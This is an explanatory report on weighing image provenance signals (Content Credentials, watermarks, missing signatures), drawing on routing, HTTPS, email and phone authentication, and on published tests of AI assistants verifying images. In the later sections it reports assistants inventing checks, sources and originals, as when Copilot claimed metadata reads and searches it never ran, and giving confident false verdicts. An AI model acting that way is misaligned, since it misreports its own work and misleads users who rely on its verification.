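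When the researchers submitted one of these images to the public Content Credentials Verify website, it labelled the second version as human-edited and didn't mention AI. Its only warning was that it didn't recognise their homemade certificate. The researchers argue that the specification lets a signer leave out the AI origin. C2PA's guidance is stricter than that, because it requires a source type for newly created content. But a signer can present the picture as an existing file that somebody opened, and then the record doesn't have to include how the file was made.

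Nemecek and colleagues then tried reading both signals and flagging any valid record that doesn't mention AI when the watermark indicates it. This joint check correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including versions that were compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The detector matched about half of the watermark's 256 bits on unmarked images, as random guessing would, and at least 90% on every marked image. The test used only one watermark and no camera photographs. If a weaker watermark disappeared during editing, the misleading record would be the only signal left.

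An assistant that finds both a valid signature and an AI watermark on a picture should first check whether they conflict. A phone can sign a photograph at capture, and its owner can later use an AI tool that adds a watermark. Both signals are then correct, because they describe different moments in the picture's history. Version 2.3 of C2PA's specification recommends stating in each record whether its list of actions is complete. If the list is marked complete and includes no use of AI, an AI watermark contradicts it.

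How much an AI watermark should count depends on the record it accompanies. Suppose that, among a million genuine and a million fabricated photographs, 2,000 of the genuine ones and ten of the fabricated ones have a capture credential. An AI watermark also appears on 200 of those genuine photographs, because their owners retouched them, and on eight of those fabricated ones. The ratio of genuine to fabricated photographs is then 200 to 1 among those with the credential and 25 to 1 among those with both signals. The watermark greatly weakens the evidence from the credential, but the two together are still evidence that a photograph is genuine.

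Multiplying separate ratios could give the opposite answer. If 30% of all fabricated photographs and 0.1% of all genuine ones have the watermark, its ratio is 1 to 300. Multiplying that by 200 gives 0.67, which counts against the picture. This calculation is wrong because it ignores that people whose phones sign photographs may also be the people whose editing tools add watermarks. But if the record lists only edits, it gives little evidence of a camera, and the watermark should normally outweigh the record.

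### Why a credential fails

The reason for a failure matters more than the word "invalid", and the specification's status codes usually provide it.

| What failed | Common innocent cause | How to read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The picture's hash does not match | Cropping, resizing or re-encoding, or the wrong record | Little evidence either way; ask for the original |
| The certificate has expired and there is no trusted timestamp | The file is old | No evidence of tampering |
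| The issuer has revoked the certificate | A flaw or theft that also affects honest users | Treat roughly as unsigned |
| The issuer is not on the accepted list | A small publisher or a test certificate | The signer's identity is unknown |
| The signature does not match the record's own statements | File damage or faulty software | More suspicious, because resizing a picture does not rewrite its record |

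Most broken credentials are probably weak evidence of forgery, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. If 0.2% of genuine photographs carry a capture credential and these break as often as the credentials in IPTC's July survey (2 in 15), about 0.03% of genuine photographs have a broken one. Deceivers have little reason to leave a broken credential on a fake, because they can delete it and most pictures are unsigned anyway. Many broken credentials therefore probably come from ordinary software, and an assistant that treated them as signs of forgery would mostly penalise honest people who had tried to sign their photographs.

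An invalid record shouldn't raise confidence in a picture either. The specification advises tools not to display information from an invalid record, and requires any tool that does so to warn users not to attribute it to the signer. If an assistant finds a camera maker's name in an invalid record, it shouldn't tell the user that the company's camera took the picture.

When a picture has lost its credential, a watermark can sometimes make up for the loss by leading to a stored copy, because the checker can compare the hash in that copy with the picture. Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of credential, watermark and fingerprint results for media signed in a secure data centre. (A fingerprint is a code for finding similar images in a database.) Twenty combinations gave high confidence, and in each of them either the attached credential was valid or the watermark led to a stored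 credential whose hash matched.

This helps when a platform has removed the metadata without changing the image data. A screenshot or re-encoded copy has a different hash, so the recovered record shows only that the picture probably derives from a signed one. Someone may have altered it since, so the assistant should compare it with the original if it can get a copy.

Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results and leave weaker ones to forensic investigators. This would prevent many of the misunderstandings that reversal attacks exploit, but it would also make an empty result weaker evidence that a picture is genuine. In the earlier example, where 30% of fabricated pictures carry a readable AI-origin mark, finding nothing had a ratio of 1.43. If the tool hides two-thirds of those marks as too uncertain, the ratio falls to 1.11. An assistant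 that relies on such a tool therefore needs to know which results the tool hides.

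## How web, email, telephone and routing systems treated unsigned traffic

Software had to handle unsigned material long before Content Credentials existed. Internet routers, web browsers, mail servers and phone networks all went through a long period when only some sources signed their traffic, and routing and telephony are still in that period. At each stage, the people who ran these systems had to decide how harshly to treat unsigned traffic, some of which came from honest sources that had not yet adopted signing.

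### Routing separates missing records from wrong ones

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks that announce to each other which blocks of addresses they can reach. Each announcement is called a route. A network can announce a block that belongs to someone else, by mistake or to intercept traffic. To prevent this, the holder of a block can publish a signed record that names the network allowed to announce it.

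*BGP Prefix Origin Validation* (RFC 6811; Mohapatra, Scudder and colleagues, 2013) is the standard for checking routes against these records. A route is "Valid" if a record matches it, "Invalid" if at least one record covers the block but none matches, and "NotFound" if no record covers the block. Huston and Michaelson (2012) had already explained that a third state, which they called "unknown", is needed while only some holders publish records, because software can't reliably class a route without one as invalid. The standard also gives the label "NotFound" to routes that nobody checked, so the label doesn't distinguish them from routes that were checked and had no covering record.

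*Origin Validation Operation Based on the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)* (RFC 7115; Bush, 2014) advises operators to prefer Valid routes, keep using NotFound routes at a lower preference, and drop Invalid ones. Bush expected operators to need NotFound routes "for a long time". The lower preference rarely penalizes a missing record, because a router uses it to choose between routes to the same block, and if no record covers that block, all those routes are NotFound.

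*RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory, 2024) reports that records covered a majority of routes under IPv4, the older and more common address system, for the first time on 1 May 2024. By early 2026, 60.3% of routes worldwide were Valid, 37.7% NotFound and 2.0% Invalid, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). An operator who dropped every NotFound route would still lose more than a third of all routes.

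Averages like these can go out of date quickly. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that coverage in China rose from 4% to 81% in a few months of 2026, while South Korea's stayed near zero. A missing record for a Chinese route was normal in March but unusual by the summer.

Dropping Invalid routes has worked fairly well. According to Kentik, they now rarely spread beyond a third of the internet. But dropping them also gave attackers a new way to cause harm. *New Milestones in RPKI ROV Adoption* (Kloots, 2024) describes how an intruder logged into the account of the phone company Orange España with the password "ripeadmin" and changed its records, which made many of its genuine routes Invalid. Internet service dropped throughout Spain. Mohapatra and colleagues had warned of this kind of attack eleven years earlier, and had also pointed out that a forged route can pass as Valid if the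 attacker adds the rightful network's number as its origin.

An assistant shouldn't copy the harsh treatment of Invalid routes. Routing records sit in a separate public database, so nothing that happens to a route in transit can strip or damage them. A photograph's credential, however, normally travels inside the file, where an ordinary crop can break it.

### Chrome's warnings became stronger as adoption rose

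A website that uses HTTPS has a certificate for its domain name and encrypts its connection to the visitor. Older HTTP connections have neither protection. Until 2017, Google's Chrome browser showed only a neutral icon for HTTP pages. Google's *Moving towards a more secure web* (2016) reported that users did not see a missing "secure" icon as a warning and stopped noticing warnings that appeared too often. Google therefore planned to introduce warnings in steps.

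The table combines that plan with the dates in VentureBeat's *Chrome will start marking all HTTP sites as not secure in July*. Its adoption figures come from Google's *A secure web is here to stay* (2018) and *A milestone for Chrome security*, and from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025).

| Step | Nearest published share of Chrome traffic on HTTPS | Treatment of HTTP pages |
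| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2017 | Just over half of desktop page loads (September 2016) | "Not secure" on pages that collect passwords or card numbers |
| October 2017 | Over 68% on Android and Windows (February 2018) | Also when users enter any data, and on every HTTP page in private windows |
| July 2018 | 76% on Android, 85% on ChromeOS | "Not secure" on every HTTP page |
| October 2026 | From nearly 97% on Linux to over 99% on Android and Mac, for public sites (2025) | Chrome asks permission before connecting |

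Chrome's warnings began with the pages where an intercepted connection could do the most damage. Chrome started interrupting users only after HTTP had become rare on public sites. In a trial before the last step, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact* that Chrome also doesn't keep warning users about HTTP sites they have approved.

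HTTPS adoption rose quickly during the early steps. On Android it rose from 42% to 76% in the nearly two years before July 2018. Google says the warnings motivate site owners, but free certificates spread in the same period, so we can't tell from these figures how much the warnings contributed. Growth levelled off around 2020, although every HTTP page still carried a warning. Thompson and colleagues say that for many of the organisations still using HTTP, switching wasn't especially hard but hadn't received attention.

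The October 2026 default exempts private addresses such as 192.168.0.1, which many home and office networks reuse. No single person owns such an address, so no certificate authority can confirm who controls it. These addresses made up a large part of the remaining HTTP traffic on some systems. On Linux, for example, leaving them out raises the HTTPS share from 84% to nearly 97%. An assistant should make a similar exception for photographs from phones that can't sign them.

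The "Not secure" warning is true of every HTTP page, however honest its owner, because anyone on the network path can read or change the page. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, justify the new prompt on the same ground, noting that the old label appeared only after the connection had exposed the user's data. A missing credential, by contrast, does no harm to a photograph and is only evidence about its origin.

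### Phishing sites got certificates too

Phishing sites imitate banks, shops and other services to steal passwords. The security firm PhishLabs found that under 3% of them used HTTPS in the third quarter of 2016 and almost 25% did a year later, according to Global Security Mag's *APWG research indicates that 25% of phishing sites are now abusing HTTPS*. Anderson reports in *49% of All Phishing Sites Have SSL Certificates and Display Green Padlock* that the share reached 49% in late 2018. It was 82% in the second quarter of 2021, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2021* (2021).

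HTTPS became much weaker evidence of a site's honesty between 2016 and 2021. In 2016, about 50% of Chrome page loads and 3% of phishing sites used HTTPS, a ratio of about 17 to 1. By 2021 the figures were at least 95% and 82%, and the ratio had fallen to about 1.2 to 1. These ratios are rough because they use Chrome page loads as a stand-in for honest sites, and a few large sites account for many loads.

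The likelihood ratio for missing HTTPS fell from 0.52 (50 ÷ 97) in 2016 to 0.28 (5 ÷ 18) in 2021. The absence of a certificate therefore became more suspicious, while its presence lost nearly all its value as evidence. An assistant can't assume that the two signals will strengthen or weaken together.

The certificates were real, but 90% of those on phishing sites in the 2021 data were the weakest kind, which confirms only that the holder controls a domain name. Many users thought they proved more than that. Help Net Security's *Google Chrome will lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites* reports that only 11% of participants in Google's 2021 research correctly understood Chrome's lock icon. Google replaced the icon in 2023, noting that nearly all phishing sites displayed it too.

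Camera signatures should be harder for deceivers to get than domain certificates, which are free and automatic. But if a cheap app could get an accepted capture credential for any picture, those credentials could weaken as evidence just as quickly.

### Email lets domain owners announce that they sign

Email uses two kinds of check. With SPF, the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server signs each message, and the receiving server looks up the domain's public key to test the signature. Legitimate mail can fail either check. Forwarding sends a message through a server that isn't on the list, and a mailing list that adds a footer can break the signature. The DKIM standard, RFC 6376, therefore advises receivers to treat a message with only broken signatures as if it were unsigned, which is a better model for photographs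 than the routing rule.

A third standard, DMARC, lets a domain's owner publish a policy for mail that shows the domain in its "From" line but passes neither check for that domain. The owner can ask receivers to take no action, treat the mail as suspicious, or reject it. Owners usually start with no action and collect reports from receivers to see which of their own messages fail, so they can fix those before choosing a stricter policy.

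Google was slow to require these checks from everyone. In December 2013 it reported that 91.4% of the non-spam mail reaching Gmail users already came from authenticated senders, but its rules for bulk senders did not take effect until February 2024. Anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, while smaller senders need only SPF or DKIM. When Google announced the rules, it said that an earlier requirement for some form of authentication had cut the unauthenticated messages Gmail users received by 75%.

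Google's strictest email requirements apply to companies with the staff to meet them, and a small club that emails its members has less to do. Google doesn't treat authentication as proof of good behaviour, since spammers can authenticate their own domains. Its rules also require bulk senders to keep their spam complaint rate below 0.3%.

### Some signed phone calls are more suspicious than unsigned ones

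Callers can fake the number that appears on the recipient's phone. Under the STIR/SHAKEN framework, the phone company that puts a call onto the network signs the number and adds a grade, according to *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a notice from the FCC, the US telephone regulator. An A means the company knows the customer and knows that the customer has the right to use the number. A B means it knows only the customer, and a C means it can confirm neither.

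*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (TransNexus, 2026) reports that 54.8% of calls arrived signed that month, the highest share so far in the company's data from hundreds of phone companies that use its products. Robocalls made up 3.2% of all calls. The first three rows below use the published rates, and the last row and the likelihood ratios are calculated from them. A ratio above 1 means that the result is more common among other calls than among robocalls.

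| Signature on arrival | Share of all calls | Robocalls among them | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 2.0 |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 0.84 |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 0.39 |
| None of these | 52.5% | about 3.5% | 0.92 |

The three grades add up to less than 54.8%, so the last row probably includes some signed calls as well as the unsigned ones. Even so, a call without a grade is only slightly more likely to be a robocall than the average call, and much less likely to be one than a call graded C. About 43% of robocalls arrive with one of the three grades, so software that trusted every signed call and distrusted every unsigned one would do badly.

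An A attestation is only modest evidence in a call's favour, partly because some phone companies give it too freely. The ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among the calls they signed gave 71% of those calls an A. A robocaller can also have the right to use its number, in which case the A is correct but the call is still unwanted.

Many calls lose their signatures on the way because STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based phone networks, and older circuits drop the signature. TNS (2025) found that 86% of traffic between the largest US carriers was signed in 2024, while the share between smaller carriers fell by nearly 25%. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025*, TransNexus suspects that some companies route calls over old circuits to hide that they signed them.

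The FCC puts most of the pressure on phone companies, which must sign calls on their internet-based networks and may accept calls only from companies that have filed a plan against robocalls. It lists forbidden numbers, call analytics and traces of earlier illegal calls as grounds for blocking calls. A missing signature is not listed, although analytics software can take signatures into account. In May 2026, the FCC proposed stricter standards for the grades and fewer exemptions from signing.

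### When a missing credential should start to count

These systems penalised missing signatures only where most honest sources could already sign, and photographs are far from that point. In IPTC's November survey, 0.54% of images on news sites carried a credential. A warning on every unsigned image would have appeared on more than 99% of the images on those sites, and readers would soon have learned to ignore it. Assistants can still follow Chrome's example by starting with cases where a mistake would do serious harm and the source is known to sign.

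DMARC suggests a way to identify those sources. A news agency could publish a statement that it has signed every photograph it has released since a certain date. An assistant would then have a reason to doubt an unsigned picture under the agency's name, provided the file came directly from the agency. The agency would first need a trial period, as DMARC allows, to catch failures like those on IPTC's website.

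The comparison fails for pictures that already exist. A website owner who gets a certificate today protects every later visit, including visits to pages written twenty years ago, but a bystander can't add a capture credential to a photograph taken in 2015. Signing the file now would show only that it existed by the time of signing. However many new cameras sign their pictures, a large stock of genuine photographs will always remain unsigned.

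Suppose that 99% of new genuine photographs eventually arrive with a readable credential, that no older ones do, and that fabricated ones never carry any signal. If 30% of the genuine photographs users ask about are older, then g, the share of genuine photographs with a credential, is 69.3% overall, and a missing credential lowers a 90% estimate to 73%. That figure is wrong for both groups, because the estimate should stay at 90% for a picture presented as a photograph from 2015 and fall to 8% for one presented as a photograph of yesterday's flood. The assistant should therefore use the rate for the picture's claimed date. Deceivers would then have a reason to present new fakes as old photographs, which would lower the prior for old pictures.

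## What AI assistants now do with unsigned images and video

OpenAI and Google both warn that a picture could still come from AI even if their tools find no provenance signal. Assistants often don't follow this advice. In published tests, they have called fakes real without any means of checking them, and called genuine photographs fake. Some of these errors came from giving a missing signal the wrong weight, and others came from checks that never ran or sources that didn't exist.

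### What the companies say about an empty result

OpenAI's "not_detected" result covers only OpenAI's own signals. According to OpenAI, even an image from ChatGPT can get this result if it has lost its signals or came from a model that predates them.

The developer version also helps distinguish an unchecked file from one with no signal. If a check doesn't apply to a file type, the response omits that check instead of reporting "not_detected", and a failed request returns an error. The separate field for the file's Content Credential distinguishes an invalid record from an absent one, a difference that an assistant hides if it passes on only "not detected".

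Google's guidance for its Gemini app is less careful. *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* tells users that if Gemini finds no SynthID watermark, the file "wasn't created or edited by Google AI", though another company's AI could have made it. The warning about other companies is right, but the statement about Google is too strong, because the same page says that the detector can miss a watermark after many alterations and that a very simple picture or a small edit may not carry a detectable one.

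*We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced that Google had opened its SynthID Detector website to the public in October 2026. The site's wording for a missing watermark is better. In *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) uploaded a picture made with Grok, xAI's assistant. The site found no watermark and called it "unlikely" that AI from a company using SynthID had made the picture. It added that the picture could have come from another company's AI, or from one of these companies before it adopted the watermark.

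### Which marks each tool can read

Each company's tool looks for a different set of marks. EBU Spotlight, a verification site run by the European Broadcasting Union, compared the main tools in summer 2026. The table updates that comparison with the companies' own pages and Simons (2026), *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*.

| Tool | Marks it looks for | Files it accepts |
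| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini app | SynthID from Google's own tools, and Content Credentials from products on C2PA's approved list | Images, video, audio |
| SynthID Detector | SynthID from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow | Images, video, audio |
| OpenAI's tool | OpenAI's credentials and SynthID watermarks | Images, audio |
| Meta's tool | Content Seal, Meta's own watermark | Images, video, audio |
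| TikTok's tool | Credentials and watermarks from the AI tools of its owner, ByteDance | Images, video |

The same picture can therefore give an empty result in the Gemini app and a positive one on Google's website. Suppose that 10% of fabricated pictures carry a readable Google watermark, another 20% carry an OpenAI one, and genuine photographs carry neither. If the initial estimate that a picture is genuine is 90%, finding nothing in the Gemini app would raise it to 90.9%, and finding nothing on the website would raise it to 92.8%. Neither result justifies telling a user that the picture is real.

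Gemini also can't read some Content Credentials. It supports only version 2.2 and later of the format and can't read a record stored on a server separately from the file. A genuine photograph with an older or remote record may therefore seem to have no valid credential. Gemini limits each user to about ten image checks a day, and any picture after that counts as unchecked.

Ordinary editing can make a detector's failure to find anything much weaker evidence. The Next Web's *Meta's AI detector can't catch its own cropped fakes* reports that Reuters made 40 pictures with Muse Image, Meta's image generator, and Meta's tool recognised all of them. After Reuters cropped the pictures to between a third and a half of their size, the tool missed 55%. If the tool never flags pictures from other sources, it is only about 1.8 times as likely to find nothing on a cropped picture from elsewhere as on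 a cropped picture from Muse Image. The same result on an uncropped picture would nearly rule out Muse Image.

### Sora videos without their logo

The largest measured failure rates come from videos with their visible logo removed. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes a test by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. Its analysts used Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to make 20 videos, each illustrating a false claim. They removed the moving Sora logo with a free online tool and uploaded the versions with and without the logo to three assistants. For each video they asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", which gave 40 prompts per assistant for each version.

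| Assistant | Failed without the logo | Failed with the logo | Admitted it could not detect AI content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok | 38 of 40 (95%) | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 31 of 40 (78%) | 0% | 10% |

NewsGuard counted a refusal to answer as a failure because the user still didn't learn that the video was AI-generated. But "I can't tell" may be the correct answer for an assistant with no suitable tool, so these figures somewhat overstate how often the assistants were misleading. Chomnalez and Marchl report that the assistants more typically gave confident denials than admitted they couldn't tell. For example, ChatGPT said that a video about digital identity cards did "not appear to be AI-generated".

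Failure rates rose by 65 to 85 percentage points without the logo. The assistants usually cited the logo when they recognised a video as AI-generated, and it also seemed to prompt them to search more thoroughly for fact-checks. But deceivers can remove the logo for free, so its absence should hardly change an assistant's estimate of how likely a video is to be genuine.

The assistants also treated videos they hadn't checked as if they had passed a check. An OpenAI executive told NewsGuard that ChatGPT couldn't determine whether content was AI-generated, and a Google spokesman said that Gemini's verification covered only Google's own AI, so neither assistant could rule out that a video came from Sora. ChatGPT and Gemini nevertheless said that news sources supported a fake video of an immigration agent arresting a six-year-old. A rule about watermarks wouldn't fix that error, because it came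 from false corroboration.

Gemini did much better on images it had a detector for. In five further tests, NewsGuard removed the visible marks from images made with Google's Nano Banana Pro, and Gemini identified all five as AI-generated.

### When the check itself goes wrong

An assistant can also report a provenance result that its detector didn't give for that file. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* describes three attempts to check a picture the White House posted in January 2026, which showed the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, the homeland security secretary had posted a version of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed.

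The Intercept asked Gemini whether the picture carried SynthID. Gemini first answered that Google's AI had probably made or changed it. Several hours later, Gemini called the picture "an authentic photograph" and described Levy Armstrong as stoic, without mentioning SynthID. On a third attempt, less than an hour later, Gemini reported that SynthID showed the picture was not made with Google AI, and added that the tool couldn't rule out other AI products.

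The second answer seems to be a guess made after a tool call failed or was skipped. The other two contradict each other, and the published evidence doesn't show which was wrong. Google said it couldn't reproduce the first answer. Even if the third answer was correct, it gave little reason to think the picture was genuine, because other software could have added the tears. The earlier version of the picture and the account of Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the arrest, were much better evidence.

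In *Warning*, a July 2026 article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Schenk traced another set of contradictions to a specific fault. Schenk uploaded a genuine file and an AI-generated one to Gemini in the same chat, and repeated this in four chats with different orders and file types. Every time, Gemini repeated the first file's result for the second. It reported a watermark in a genuine photograph that followed an AI image, and no watermark in an AI video that followed a genuine one.

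Each time, the screen briefly showed that Gemini was contacting a detection tool, so a user had good reason to believe the answer. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the fault, and Schenk's tests appeared to confirm this. Gemini was reporting the result for the wrong file, so the error did not come from how it weighed a missing signal. An assistant could make such faults easier to notice by naming the file and the tool beside each result.

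### Genuine photographs called fake

Assistants also mistake real photographs for AI-generated ones. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* describes a 2025 test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Researchers gave seven models ten photographs by professional photojournalists and asked whether each was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. The models were ChatGPT's o4-mini-high and GPT-5, and versions of Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Only 14 of 280 answers gave the correct place, date and photographer. Every model called at least one photograph AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six of the ten.

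The models often justified these verdicts by wrongly claiming that no news outlet had published the photograph. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph from Gaza, saying that "a thorough reverse search did not find this exact image" in reputable outlets. This is the closest of the published cases to misjudging missing provenance, although GPT-5 relied on a missing publication record rather than a missing credential.

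A search that finds nothing is the same kind of evidence as a missing credential, so GPT-5's reasoning would have been sound only if its search usually found genuine agency photographs. The Tow Center found that most of the models searched for a written description of the picture instead of matching the picture itself, and that GPT-5 seemed to use image matching only some of the time. An empty result from a search based on a description should have counted for little.

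One of the ten photographs showed a flooded street in Valencia in October 2024. Perplexity identified it correctly from clues such as a Spanish number plate and the style of the buildings, though it got none of the other nine completely right. Grok noticed many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a passer-by's "Venice Beach" T-shirt and concluded that the flood was in Venice. A user might have taken this misidentification as proof that a correct caption was false.

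### How investigators confirmed the Minab photographs

After a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated. The photograph was later verified as authentic.

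Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, investigated photographs of the burial after an account in India dismissed them as fake. It used an image from Google Maps to match the scene to the Minab cemetery. Iran's embassy in India had posted one of the disputed photographs in a set of four, which gave investigators more views of the burial to compare. The embassy had an interest in the story, but the cemetery match didn't depend on the embassy's honesty.

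These methods establish different parts of the caption. Matching the cemetery shows where the photograph was taken, but not when or why people dug the graves. For the wider story, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, cites an analysis of satellite images that found multiple strikes and burn marks around a school in the city. None of this evidence required a credential, and the lack of one would have been a poor reason to doubt the photographs.

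Full Fact found that another widely shared image related to the same strike was AI-generated and didn't match the pictures of the graves that Iranian state media had released. In Full Fact's later trial of AI models, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral as real. Treating images with general suspicion would have avoided that mistake, but it would also have led the models to reject the genuine photographs.

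### Two pictures of Mitch McConnell

In summer 2026, US senator Mitch McConnell stayed out of public view for weeks after going into hospital. A picture that appeared to show him in great distress, covered in tubes, spread on Reddit and X. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in the picture, and that the watermark had survived screenshots and reposting.

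On 12 July, McConnell's office released a genuine photograph of him with his wife. Some social media users called it AI-generated, and others said it dated from a hospital stay in 2023. Grok repeated the claim about 2023 and called the image the "exact same" photograph (McCullough, 2026, *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*). McCullough found no copy from before 12 July. Getty photographs from May 2023 show McConnell in the same checked shirt, which may have encouraged the mistake.

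Grok made a false identification with no dated source to support it, and missing provenance doesn't seem to have played any part. OpenAI's and Google's tools found no signals in the photograph. That was slight evidence that it was genuine, but a careful deceiver who had seen the first fake exposed by its watermark would have chosen a generator that didn't add one.

Other evidence was much stronger. Two forensic experts found no sign of AI generation, and the newspaper in McConnell's hand matched the sports page of that day's *Washington Post*. Unless somebody edited the newspaper in, the photograph can't be older than the paper. A trusted timestamp couldn't have shown that.

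### Invented originals and invented checks

An assistant can interpret a provenance signal correctly and still mislead the user by adding to it. Novak asked Gemini about an AI-generated picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Gemini correctly identified the picture as AI-generated or edited, but then described an "original" photograph of the two men without the mascot, supposedly taken in Florida in March 2024.

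Novak found no such photograph. When asked for it, Gemini linked to a post showing the two men shaking hands. A SynthID watermark can't show whether an earlier photograph existed or what was in it. Gemini's answer would have left a user believing that most of a fabricated scene was real.

The Tow Center recorded a more elaborate case, in which researchers gave Copilot a screenshot of a photograph from an earthquake in Myanmar. Copilot claimed to have read the file's metadata, though the screenshot had no such metadata. It also claimed to have searched for the picture with three services, checked for watermarks and consulted copyright records. It concluded that John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow.

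When an assistant invents checks like these, it reports that it found nothing when it never looked, and a user may reasonably rely on that report. An assistant should therefore report a check only when a tool has returned a response.

### What wider tests show about error rates

In February 2026, Full Fact began putting questions to AI models just before publishing its fact-checks. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4, all through their APIs. In the first five months it recorded 39 major errors. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so the error rate is unknown.

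Its list does show what kinds of error occurred. In 14 of the 33 entries from before publication, at least one model accepted a fake or edited picture or video as real. In ten others, a model assigned genuine material to the wrong place, date or event. A model called genuine footage AI-generated in only one entry, which concerned a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates. But Full Fact mostly asks about claims it is about to debunk, so the models had few chances to reject something true.

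OpenAI objected that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. A model that never receives the file can't check it for a provenance signal. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that its retest on the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the claims. But Full Fact's articles were online by then, and several models had already corrected themselves by citing them, so Google's retest may partly have measured whether Gemini could find the answer. Somebody who asks about a flood on the day it happens won't have a fact-check to rely on.

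Similar errors have appeared in Google's search products. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) found that the AI summaries failed on at least ten misleading clips. RNZ (2025) reports that Google's AI Mode classified a fabricated picture of a former Philippine lawmaker as authentic.

An assistant that finds no provenance signal might use a detector that looks for traces of AI in the pixels, but these detectors also make errors. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports a NewsGuard test of five detectors on 15 genuine photographs connected with the Iran war, and on versions of them that the analysts had altered with AI to change their meaning. The table shows four of the five detectors.

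| Detector | Genuine photographs called AI-generated | Heavily altered versions called AI-generated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

The fifth detector, Hive, didn't flag any of the genuine photographs. Together, the five detectors raised 10 false alarms in 75 checks of genuine photographs, or 13%. At these rates, ScamAI is only twice as likely to flag a heavily altered picture as a genuine one, so its warning would lower a 90% estimate that a picture is genuine to 82%. Sightengine raised no false alarms but missed two-thirds of the altered pictures, so the absence of a warning from it would raise the estimate only to 93%. Because the test used only 15 genuine photographs, a detector that flagged none of them could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about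 20%.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI-generated. When Blachez and colleagues used AI only to improve the lighting and blur the background, ScamAI flagged 93% of the pictures and Sightengine flagged 27%. Hive rated a genuine video of Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu in a café 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, apparently because somebody had blurred the background. Social media users cited the result as proof that he was dead. Comparison with other pictures from the same café showed that the video was genuine.

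Provenance tools can also raise false alarms. Full Fact (2026) reported in October that Google's detector had labelled five apparently real images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation. An assistant that relied on the earlier version would have wrongly treated the images as made or edited with AI, the opposite of the mistake in the Sora test.

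No one seems to have published a rerun of NewsGuard's Sora test on newer models, and NewsGuard named only the products it tested, not the versions. More recent comparisons cover single pictures. In September 2026, an altered photograph appeared to show Elon Musk balancing cutlery on his finger at a White House dinner. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reports that Grok repeatedly called it authentic, ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Copilot cited insufficient evidence. Copilot's answer would have been reasonable if the unsigned file had been the only evidence, but the photo agency Getty had the original, and comparing the two exposed the alteration.

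## How labels and AI verdicts change readers' trust in unsigned material

Readers who see "AI-generated" labels on some posts in a feed may trust the unlabelled posts a little more. They may also trust a post a little more after an assistant reports that it found no watermark. Several experiments have measured this effect for platform labels. There is less evidence on assistants' verdicts, although these now reach millions of people.

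### Trust in pictures without an AI label

*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) reports an April 2025 experiment in which 877 German Instagram users saw twelve posts in the platform's style. Six contained press photographs of real events, and six contained pictures that AI had generated or altered. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random, carried a label reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

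Either label lowered the rating of an AI picture by about 0.09. Ratings of unlabelled pictures rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The rise was statistically significant for authentic photographs (0.024) but not for unlabelled AI pictures (0.011). Pawelczyk and colleagues note that the study was too small to establish whether the two gains differ.

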